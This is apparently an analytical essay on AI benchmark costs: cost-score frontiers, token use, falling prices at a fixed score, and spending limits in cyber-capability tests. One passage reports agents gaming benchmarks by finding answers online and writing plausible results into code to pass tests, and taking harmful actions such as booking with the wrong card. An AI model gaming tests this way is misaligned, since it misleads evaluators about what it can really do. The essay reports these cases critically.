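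However, HAL overstated the cost of one specialised scaffold, SWE-Agent, which it used for the SWE-bench tasks. SWE-Agent saves money by caching, but HAL charged its cached tokens at the full price. Some of the general-purpose scaffold's apparent savings on SWE-bench may therefore be due to this accounting error.

Artificial Analysis makes models easier to compare by running them all in its own scaffold, Stirrup, on several of its benchmarks. The comparison still isn't neutral, because some models will suit Stirrup better than others, just as Claude and OpenAI models suited different web scaffolds in HAL.

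### Six agents on business tasks

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehta (2025) proposed a framework called CLEAR, which stands for cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability. He tested it with six agents on 300 business tasks, including customer support, data analysis and checking compliance with regulations.

| Agent | Efficacy | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-Tuned | 70.3% | $0.27 |
| ReAct-GPT-o3 | 68.7% | $0.31 |
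| Plan-Execute | 71.9% | $1.24 |
| ToolFormer | 69.5% | $1.89 |
| ReAct-GPT4 | 72.3% | $2.87 |
| Reflexion | 74.1% | $5.12 |

Domain-Tuned, a version of Meta's Llama model with extra training for this kind of work, beats ReAct-GPT-o3 and ToolFormer on both cost and efficacy, which is mainly accuracy. Those two are therefore not on the frontier. The other four agents are, since each one that costs more also has higher efficacy.

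Mehta draws the frontier differently. He puts ReAct-GPT-o3 on it, although Domain-Tuned is better on all five of his dimensions. He also says that Plan-Execute dominates Reflexion, but Reflexion scores 2.2 points higher. Plan-Execute may well be the better purchase, depending on what a correct answer is worth.

If efficacy is the share of tasks solved, the method from the previous section implies that Plan-Execute is worth its extra cost over Domain-Tuned when a solved task is worth more than about $61. Reflexion is worth its extra cost over Plan-Execute when a solved task is worth more than about $176. Many business tasks are worth less than that, though some legal and financial ones are worth far more.

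Mehta's main finding is that the most accurate agents cost 4.4 to 10.8 times as much as efficient alternatives of similar quality, but this range doesn't follow from his table. Reflexion, the most accurate agent, cost 4.1 times as much as Plan-Execute, 16.5 times as much as ReAct-GPT-o3 and 19 times as much as Domain-Tuned. The paper also attributes the same range to earlier work by Aisera, a company that compared specialised agents with general models. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* repeats the range as a finding from CLEAR, but the figures in the table are safer to rely on.

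Even those figures support only a rough conclusion, because all six agents score within 5.4 points of one another, and with 300 tasks each score has a margin of error of about five points. Their costs differ 19-fold. Domain-Tuned is quite possibly as accurate as Reflexion, in which case there would be no reason to pay for Reflexion. But Mehta defines cost as covering tokens, running the model and infrastructure, and doesn't mention the extra training that Domain-Tuned needed. A company with only a few hundred tasks might never recover that expense.

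Mehta also repeated 60 of the tasks ten times each to measure how often an agent succeeds eight times in a row. Domain-Tuned did so 72.8% of the time, more than its 70.3% success rate in single attempts. That would be impossible on the same set of tasks, so the 60 tasks were probably easier for it than the full 300, and the two columns are not comparable.

The study's best evidence on the value of cost figures is a survey of 15 people who manage AI projects in companies. They rated how ready the agents were for use. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with efficacy alone, 0.58 with efficacy and cost together, and 0.83 with all five CLEAR dimensions. Adding cost improved the prediction, but adding the other three dimensions, including reliability, improved it more.

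### Models on the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis runs a wider range of current models than either study. In its June 2026 figures, the choice of model depended on budget.

| Model, June 2026 | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | $3.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | $0.04 |

No model in this table both scores higher and costs less than another. GPT-5.5 scored 11 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro and cost 95 cents more per task, while Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than GPT-5.5 and cost a further 79 cents. According to Artificial Analysis, Opus took 6.4 minutes per task, compared with 3.7 for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 had the highest score but was unavailable at the time, so Opus 4.8 was the highest-scoring model customers could buy.

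The index averages accuracy on some benchmarks with ratings and penalties on others, so an index point doesn't correspond to one solved task in a hundred. A buyer therefore can't calculate the value of each correct answer directly from these scores. At the costs in the table, a company with 10,000 similar tasks would pay about $400 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, $9,900 for GPT-5.5 and $17,800 for Opus 4.8. The company would still have to test whether DeepSeek's answers were good enough.

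Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) gives it a score of 61, against 60 for Fable 5, at a 26% lower cost per task. Artificial Analysis described the scores as effectively tied, so a buyer who saw only the scores could have chosen either model. Opus 5's lower cost left little reason to choose Fable 5 for this kind of work.

Costs would not have changed a buyer's choice between Opus 5 and Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' set of long office tasks. Artificial Analysis rates models on this benchmark with Elo scores, which are based on head-to-head comparisons. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a rating of 1720 for Opus 5 at $17.79 per task and 1574 for Fable 5 at $22.30 per task, so Opus 5 both scored clearly higher and cost less.

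By late October both the models and the index had changed. These were the leading results on version 5 of the index, all at maximum effort:

| Model, October 2026 | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 |

Claude Fable 5.1, which had led the index in early September, cost $13.04 per task. Opus 5.5 scored higher and cost less, so neither score nor cost favored Fable 5.1. The choice between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol again depends on budget, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored only three points lower at about an eighth of the cost. Among the ten highest-scoring models that Artificial Analysis displayed, cost per task varied more than 13-fold.

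The cost per task has risen from about $2 to $10 since the summer, partly because the new index has more long tasks. Opus 5.5 cost $5.98 per task on version 4.3.2 of the index and $10.04 on version 5, at the same token prices.

In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with a score of 65 at a cost of $26.54 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. It was also slow, at 44 minutes per task. The page uses version 5.0.1 of the index, which has the same nine benchmarks and weights as version 5, so its results are roughly comparable with October's. Fable 5.2 scored seven points above Opus 5.5 for 2.6 times the cost, and ten points above GPT-6.1 Sol for 21 times the cost, so it neither dominates those models nor is dominated by them.

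Among Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. A buyer who hesitated to switch from Carbon for such a small gain in score has no reason to stay with it once cost is included, unless Carbon does better on that buyer's own tasks.

### Lower price per token, higher cost per task

Opus 5.5 cost 61% more per task than GPT-6 Astra on version 5 of the index, even though its price per token is 60% lower. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, while GPT-6 Astra costs $10 and $50.

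The explanation has to be token use. Each of Opus's prices, including those for writing to and reading from the cache, is at most 40% of Astra's. If Opus's tokens had been charged at Astra's rates, each task would therefore have cost at least

$10.04 / 0.4 = $25.10,

which is about four times Astra's actual cost of $6.24. Opus would have been cheaper only if it had used less than 2.5 times as many tokens, assuming the same mix of tokens and the same price ratio for each kind.

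The published token counts fit this estimate. Opus 5.5 generated 260 million output tokens on version 4.3.2 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. GPT-6 Astra generated 54.3 million, according to its *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The counts may come from different versions of the index, so the ratio of nearly five is approximate. At $20 per million tokens, Opus's output would cost $5,200, about 60% of the $8,708 it took to run the model through the whole index. Most of the rest presumably went to rereading the growing conversation in each round.

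Models with the same list prices can also differ in cost per task. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave them equal scores on the index but put Astra's cost per task at about 40% of Fable's. Astra was cheaper because it used far fewer tokens, even though its cache reads cost $1 per million tokens compared with $0.25 for Fable. Astra's token prices were 2.5 times those of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a buyer who compared only price lists might have seen the new model as a poor deal.

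The cost per task can likewise rise after a price cut. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) presented Fable 5.2's new prices as a 20% cost reduction. Token prices did fall by 20%, from $10 to $8 for input, from $50 to $40 for output, and from $0.25 to $0.20 for cache reads. With unchanged token use, the cost per task would have fallen from Fable 5.1's $13.04 to about $10.43. Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task, so it must have used about 2.5 times as many tokens as Fable 5.1, weighted by price.

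Fable 5.2 read 28.3 billion input tokens while running the index, about 100 times the 275 million output tokens it wrote. Even if it had read all of its input from the cache, the input would have cost about $5,700, on top of $11,000 for the output. Both costs rise when a model works for longer.

The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was an earlier case, and Artificial Analysis (2026) published enough detail to separate the effects of price and token use. Anthropic cut the price of cache reads by 75%, from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, and left its other prices unchanged. The cut saved about $1.40 per task, which implies that the model read about 1.9 million cached tokens per task on average. But Fable 5.1 also wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5, and it still cost $3.76 per task, 20% more than Fable 5's $3.14. It would have cost $5.16 without the price cut.

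That increase applies only to the highest effort setting. One setting lower, Fable 5.1 scored 65 and cost $2.72 per task, while Fable 5 at its highest setting scored 62 and cost $3.14. Comparing the models only at their highest settings suggested that customers had to pay more for the improvement, when they could have had most of it for less than Fable 5 cost by running Fable 5.1 one setting lower.

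Model names and price tiers can also mislead. Google sells its Flash models as a cheaper tier than Pro, but *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* notes that Gemini 3.5 Flash cost more than Gemini 3.1 Pro to run on the Intelligence Index. Flash may still cost less for short answers, which leave less room for extra tokens. The reversal matters most for agents and long reasoning.

### What the costs leave unchanged

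Fable 5.2 has the highest score in these results with or without a cost column. Someone who needs the most capable model for a few important tasks may not care that it costs $26.54 per task. But the cost shows how much that buyer is paying for the last few points, and that Fable 5.2 is a poor choice for routine work. LeMagIT similarly concluded in *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) that the model performs very well at full effort but remains very expensive despite the price cut, and is less efficient at low and medium effort.

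Average costs and scores can also mislead a particular buyer. Six different models led at least one of the nine benchmarks in version 5 of the index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 46 overall but came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work through a computer's command line. An AA-Briefcase task cost $17.79 with Opus 5, more than seven times the model's average of $2.34 on the September index. A company that planned to use Opus 5 for long office projects and budgeted from the average would set aside far too little money.

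Cost figures don't show whether an agent earned its score honestly or safely. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search HAL's logs and found eight cases on AssistantBench, a web research benchmark, in which agents had found the benchmark's answers online. Some agents on other benchmarks wrote plausible results into their code to pass the tests. These shortcuts can be cheap, so they may make an agent look better on cost as well as score. Agents also took actions that would do serious harm in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. The benchmark scored such failures as zero, the same as a harmless refusal to answer.

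Mehta cites an audit in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, because the scoring rule counted doing nothing as the correct outcome for those tasks. Such an agent costs almost nothing to run, so it would be on the frontier of score and cost and would dominate any real agent that scored below 38%. Reporting costs alongside scores from a faulty benchmark can therefore make a useless system look cost-effective.

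Small errors in the scores can also move a system from one category to another. Artificial Analysis runs four of the nine benchmarks in its current index only once, according to its benchmarking methodology, and the others three or five times. Opus 5.5's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra in October may not be real. If it is, some buyers should pay the extra $3.80 per task for Opus, but if the models are equally good, Astra dominates Opus and no buyer should pay more for Opus.

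Something like this happened in September. On the 4th, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second, with Astra four points above GPT-5.6 Sol. On the 9th, it reported Fable 5.1 and Astra tied, with Astra six points above GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 had been the best model for buyers who could afford it, but by the 9th they would have been paying 2.5 times as much for it as for an equally good model. Such small score changes would affect the case for GPT-6.1 Sol in October much less, because even if its true score was two or three points lower, it would still have cost an eighth as much as Opus 5.5.

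## Progress measured at a fixed price

Costs also affect how much progress AI seems to make over time, because a new record score can come from a better model, from more spending, or from both. Suppose these are the best results on an invented benchmark in two successive years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price of a 60% score | $10 | $2 |
| Best score for $10 or less | 60% | 70% |
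| Record score and its price | 60% for $10 | 80% for $60 |

A chart of record scores would show a gain of 20 points, but the price of the record score also rose sixfold. The best score available for $10 rose by only 10 points, and the price of a 60% score fell to a fifth of its earlier level.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues estimated all three kinds of change for real benchmarks.

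### The price of a given score

Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed run prices for April 2024 to October 2025 from Epoch AI's results. They used the lowest price any company charged for each model and added a data point whenever that price fell, so the 138 data points for GPQA-Diamond come from 93 models. They also used SWE-bench Verified and practice problems for the AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

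Their main method is a regression, which fits one equation to all the results on a benchmark:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

Here t is the date in years, and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near 100%, so moving from 90% to 95% counts nearly four times as much as moving from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price among models with the same score. If β₂ is −1.67, for example, the price falls by a factor of 5.3 (e^1.67) each year.

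Gundlach and colleagues ran the regression on all the models and also on a smaller "Pareto" sample. This leaves out any model that an earlier one dominated on score and price. The table gives the estimated yearly fall in price at a given score, with 90% confidence intervals:

| Benchmark | Pareto sample | All models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8-fold (2.1 to 6.8) |
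| AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0-fold (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | 1.6-fold (0.4 to 6.9) |

The Pareto sample for SWE-bench Verified has only 13 data points, and the interval for the yearly change in price runs from a rise of nearly 50% to a 32-fold fall. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that this is consistent with no progress. Their main estimate, that prices fall five- to tenfold a year, therefore rests on science questions and mathematics, and there is little evidence that it applies to coding agents.

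They also sorted models into groups with similar GPQA-Diamond scores and fitted a separate trend to the cheapest models in each group. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group but only 1.7-fold in the lowest, so the 5.3-fold average describes neither group very well.

### Weaknesses of the estimate

The Pareto sample tends to show falling prices even when typical prices are flat. Suppose five equally good models come out one after another and cost $4, $6, $3, $7 and $5. The filter keeps only the $4 and $3 models, so the trend falls even though the average price did not. The Pareto sample is a fair way to measure the best deal available to a buyer, but it doesn't show that AI models in general became more efficient. The estimates for all models avoid this problem, and they are lower on every benchmark.

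Gundlach and colleagues also left out price increases, which they attribute mostly to cheap sellers dropping old models. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring technical progress, but customers who still needed an old model paid more. The regression also treats several prices for one model as independent observations, even though they share the same score and token count, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

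Another difficulty is that the cheapest seller may offer an altered version of an open model, which Epoch's score would not describe.

These problems make the exact rates doubtful, but they probably don't overturn the finding that prices fell. On GPQA-Diamond and AIME, even the estimates for all models have intervals well above 1.

### How much of the fall came from better algorithms

Prices can fall because of better algorithms, cheaper hardware or lower profit margins. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues studied open-weight models. Many companies can sell the same open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. In the Pareto sample, open-weight prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. The researchers divided these rates by about 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, which gave 3.2 and 3.3, and concluded that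 algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year.

The divisor of 1.43 seems to be a slight mistake. Gundlach and colleagues write that the hardware cost of a fixed level of performance falls by 30% a year, and 1 / 0.7 is 1.43. But their source, an Epoch AI page by Robi Rahman, is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*. A 30% gain in performance per dollar divides the cost by 1.3, a fall of 23%. Using 1.3 raises the estimates of algorithmic progress to 3.5 and 3.6. The difference hardly matters, since the confidence intervals for the original estimates run from about 1.4 or 1.5 to about 7 or 8.

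The choice of which models to include matters much more. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year. After the paper's hardware adjustment, the factor is 0.85, which would mean algorithms had become slightly less efficient. On AIME, the adjusted factor is 1.9. The threefold-a-year estimate therefore applies only to the best-value open models.

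Gundlach and colleagues support their estimate by comparing it with that of Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2025), who found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 after controlling for hardware. The wording suggests that this is the total over two years, which would be about 1.8-fold a year and would make the two results less similar than they look.

### The rising price of record scores

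Over the same period, the price of running the best-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. This is compatible with the falling prices above because the record score keeps rising. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, inference becomes ten times cheaper, but scoring one percentage point higher takes a hundred times as much inference. The new record then costs ten times what last year's did, even though matching last year's score now costs a tenth as much.

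The 3- to 18-fold range is rough because the paper has few data points for record-setting models, with seven for GPQA-Diamond and five for each of the other two benchmarks. The direction still fits more recent results, such as the doubling of the cost per task from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2.

Trends in token prices also differ between cheap and expensive models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that from 2020 to 2026, prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Flagship models showed almost no consistent trend, which Du attributes to the higher prices of reasoning models. If the best models' token prices aren't reliably falling and these models also generate more tokens, we would expect record results to cost more.

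Gundlach and colleagues found that the average price of a SWE-bench Verified run stayed roughly constant, rising about 1.1-fold a year, while the average for GPQA-Diamond increased. Some models cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified. Evaluators who always test the newest models therefore benefit little from the falling price of abilities that older models already had.

Gundlach and colleagues worry that access to the best models may become concentrated among people and organizations with large budgets. That could happen even while everyone else gets better models each year for the same money.

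### Whether higher spending produced the gains

The March 2026 version of the paper has a section titled "Much of GPQA-Diamond Progress can be Attributed to Higher Prices". To support this, Gundlach and colleagues predicted scores from the date, with and without the price of the run:

logit(score) = a + b · t + c · log(price)

If b, the yearly gain, shrinks a lot when the equation includes price, then much of the gain went along with higher spending.

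| Benchmark and sample | Data points | b without price | b with price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, Pareto | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| GPQA-Diamond, record-setting | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AIME, Pareto | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| AIME, record-setting | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Pareto | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| SWE-bench Verified, record-setting | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

In the Pareto sample for GPQA-Diamond, the yearly gain in log-odds falls by about half, from 1.30 to 0.68, when the regression compares models at the same price. Starting from a score of 50%, a gain of 1.30 leads to 79% after one year, and a gain of 0.68 leads to 66%.

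But among the models that set GPQA-Diamond records, controlling for price makes no difference. This is weak evidence against the claim, because there are only seven data points and each model is in the sample because it scored higher than the ones before it. The date alone explains 97% of the variation in their scores, which leaves almost nothing for price to explain. Still, people usually mean records when they talk about progress on a benchmark, and for these the regression does not support the section's title.

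The paper also reports that the record-setting models progressed 48% faster on GPQA-Diamond than the Pareto models did after the price adjustment. That figure appears to compare 1.00 with 0.68, which differ in both the sample of models and the price adjustment, so it can't isolate the effect of spending. The paper's equivalent figures for SWE-bench Verified (12%) and AIME (14%) have the same problem.

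Even the fall from 1.30 to 0.68 is only an association. A high score can cause a high price, because a provider can charge more for a better model. Developers may also release a larger model with better training, and some of the training's benefit will then appear in the regression as an effect of price.

Reasoning models cost more per question because they write more, but they can use the extra tokens well only because developers learned how to train them to. An older model with the same budget might have scored much lower. Controlling for price therefore removes part of this training advance along with the effect of higher spending.

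Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the best score available under several price caps, which shows more directly what a buyer gained. On GPQA-Diamond, progress was slower under the low caps. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, the cap made little difference. At one point, AIME scores that had required a $1.00 run were available from a $0.10 run about three months later. Spending therefore seems to have mattered more for GPQA-Diamond than for the other two, but these results don't show what caused the gains. To find that out, evaluators would have to run old and new models at several budgets each and compare how their scores change with budget.

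### Epoch AI's estimates, from 900-fold to 13-fold

In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of performance was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a much slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, although they used some of the same data.

Epoch picked many scores that models had reached on six benchmarks, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA-Diamond. For each score, it found the cheapest model that matched or beat it at each later date, then fitted a trend to the prices if there were at least four. The prices were per token, and Epoch left out reasoning models because they use so many more tokens that the comparison would have been misleading.

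The 900-fold figure is less impressive up close. Judging by the prices in Epoch's data, it comes from GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA-Diamond. The trend rests on four models:

| Model | Released | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | $6.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | $2.19 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 |

The price fell about 60-fold in seven months, mostly because of Phi 4, a small open model from Microsoft. The annual rate of 900-fold assumes that prices would have kept falling at the same pace for another five months. The price of matching GPT-4's score on the same benchmark fell 40-fold a year, based on 21 months of data.

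Gundlach and colleagues offer three explanations for their lower estimates, some more convincing than others. One is that they priced whole runs instead of tokens, which accounts for models that write more. This probably explains some of the gap, but when Epoch checked six of its trends against the cost of whole runs, the largest difference was between a rate of 200-fold a year and one of 400-fold. However, Epoch's check excluded reasoning models, which are the most likely to make a difference.

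Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that their data, which start in April 2024, miss the large price falls of the technology's earliest years. But when Epoch removed the data from before 2024, its median price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. A later start should therefore have raised the Gundlach estimate, unless prices fell much more slowly in 2025.

Gundlach and colleagues' remaining explanation, that they fitted each trend to many more models, is more persuasive. One cheap model can make a trend through four prices extremely steep. They also averaged over all scores in their main regression, while Epoch reported each score separately. When Gundlach and colleagues separated the scores, the estimate for their highest group was 31-fold, not far below Epoch's median.

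In September 2026, Epoch released a new estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Roodman and Bye calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. They estimated that this price fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the fuller report, dates the main trend from 2023.

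Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a given score falls fastest when the score is new. It drops 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The fast early decline helps explain the very large numbers from March 2025, since a trend measured over only the first seven months after a score becomes available leaves out the slower decline that follows.

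The paper's leading example is real, but it is also far from typical. The January 2025 version of OpenAI's o3 reached 75% on GPQA-Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop in price. At a rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months.

The 13-fold estimate agrees reasonably well with Gundlach and colleagues' results. The interval around their 11.7-fold figure for AIME includes all of Epoch's estimates for mathematics. Some difference would still be natural, because Epoch's new method also considers different reasoning settings and token budgets for each model. A buyer who can turn down a new model's reasoning effort has more ways to reach an old score cheaply.

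### Why an average price index falls more slowly

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far lower figure. He combined 21,024 list prices with an ability scale estimated from 64 benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given ability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

| Estimate | Period | What it tracks | Yearly fall |
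|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | April 2023 to March 2025 | Lowest token price at a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to October 2025 | Price of a run at a given score | 5- to 12-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023 to 2026 | Lowest cost of reaching a given score | 13-fold |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Average token price at a given ability | 1.7-fold |

The results differ mainly because Zhu's index covers all the models on sale that he could place on his scale, while Epoch follows the cheapest model that reaches a given score. One very cheap model can change Epoch's figure a lot but barely move an average. Zhu's approach suits an economist studying how prices changed across the market, and Epoch's is more useful to a buyer who can switch models freely.

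Zhu's price index fell almost entirely because new models were more capable but cost about as much as the old ones. The list prices of existing models dropped only 7% a year. February and September 2025 account for half of the total decline. New models included DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in February, and GPT-5 mini and nano in September. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026, although the uncertainty is large enough that prices may have fallen somewhat.

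Zhu's index also has the weakness of any price per token, since models need different numbers of tokens for the same task. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on twelve kinds of task. In 32% of the pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below that of GPT-5.4 but cost 38% more across all the tasks. An index of token prices could therefore fall while customers' bills for the same work rise. The reverse could also happen if new models need fewer tokens.

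All of these estimates assume that models with the same benchmark score have similar ability. Developers sometimes train models on test questions, usually by accident, and a cheap new model can then match an older model's score without matching its ability. Six of the ten benchmarks that Zhu used to connect older and newer models showed signs consistent with this. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of models, but in one version of his calculation it reduced the estimated yearly price fall from 59% to 32%. The rates from Epoch and from Gundlach and colleagues also rely on public benchmarks, so they may be too high for the same reason.

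### What the missing data left unanswered

It is still unclear how fast coding agents are getting cheaper at a given level of ability. Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 results from SWE-bench Verified, almost all for closed models. Epoch's 13-fold estimate doesn't settle the question, because it covers mathematics, science and games. If evaluators had recorded the price of each SWE-bench run at the time, the interval of 0.7 to 32 would probably be much narrower.

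Zhu ran into similar trouble when he tried to measure the price per completed task. Artificial Analysis' token counts came from a single measurement of each model in July or August 2026, and he had to apply them to every earlier month. He also had counts for only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch's data. His results don't establish whether the price fell or rose, and he says they can't test Epoch's estimate.

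Gundlach and colleagues also ask whether AI is getting closer to replacing a software developer efficiently. A rising score on SWE-bench Verified isn't enough to tell, because an agent could solve more problems and still cost more than the developer. Reporting run prices would help, but a proper comparison would also need the cost of the human work and of checking the agent's output.

Even complete run prices would not show how much of the fall in price reflects better technology, because providers may also have accepted lower profit margins. In March 2025, Epoch found no clear evidence that lower margins explained the fall.

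## Spending limits in tests for dangerous capabilities

Some tests measure whether a model could do serious harm, for example by breaking into a company's network without human help. Developers and governments use the results to decide who should get access to the model and what safeguards it needs. Cost data show a buyer what a model can do at a given price, but a safety tester who sees a model fail at $10 per task also needs to consider what would happen at $1,000, because an attacker can choose to spend more.

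### What a failure shows

Suppose an evaluator sets up a simulated break-in and gives a model 20 attempts at each of four spending limits:

| Limit per attempt | Successes in 20 attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0 | none |
| $100 | 1 | $2,000 |
| $1,000 | 12 | $1,667 |
| $10,000 | 13 | $15,385 |

The last column assumes that every attempt uses its full limit, so it is too high if the model sometimes finishes early.

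An evaluator who tested only at $10 would probably call the model safe, while one who tested at $1,000 would find that it usually succeeds. Both results are accurate, but the $10 test doesn't measure how the model does on longer attempts.

If a model fails a dangerous task in all 20 attempts with a $10 limit on each, that is weak evidence that it can't do the task within that limit. A model that succeeds 14% of the time would still fail all 20 attempts in about one experiment in 20. At that success rate, an attacker paying $10 per attempt would spend about $71 per success on average. The number of attempts therefore matters as well as the limit on each one. Total spending can't replace these two figures, because an agent can build on its discoveries during one $1,000 attempt but has to start again in each of a hundred $10 attempts.

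Readers also need to know whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. In this example it rises by 55 points between $100 and $1,000 and by only 5 points between $1,000 and $10,000. A failure is more reassuring if extra spending has stopped raising the score.

### How far extra spending raises scores

For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. The average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so a lower limit would have saved little money per attempt and hidden those successes.

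Success rates rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token limit doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the trend continued, the model would need about 650 million tokens to succeed half the time. That is 13 times as many tokens, but at AISI's average cost each attempt would cost only about $130.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with dangers from advanced AI, points out that each extra token adds less than the one before, and says that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens. Diminishing returns are real, but they offer little protection if the extra tokens still cost little. MIRI's chart compares the scores of different models with the tokens each one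 used, which is weaker evidence of levelling off than testing each model at many token limits.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study, did test models that way. They used seven benchmarks and five attempts per task, and measured how fast each score was still rising at the limit:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

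The result, g, is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a score rises from 40% to 43% when the token limit doubles, g is about 10. McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as having levelled off if g was below 1.

On AISI's 71 narrow cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million. But on HealthBench, a set of difficult medical conversations, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million added only 0.3 points. A low score on HealthBench is therefore much stronger evidence of what a model can't do than a low score on the cyber tasks.

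McFadyen and colleagues caution that performance that has levelled off might still improve with a different scaffold or more feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, resubmitting answers added 25 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 points when they did not. Hackers often get this kind of feedback, since they can see whether they have gained access.

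A low limit is also more likely to cut off longer tasks. In *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), AISI reports that tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. An expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, and no model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take people about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they reach the same rate on tasks that take people 14 hours. The trend in this task length over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, so a government that relied on tests with the lower limit would have underestimated both the models' cyber ability and how fast it was growing.

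### The cost of breaking into Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive research. The models had to take administrative control of a protected part of the network. AISI's earlier simulations contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but Zero Energy did not.

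| Model | Completed runs solved | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, leads with the model's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost is a better guide to what an attempt costs.

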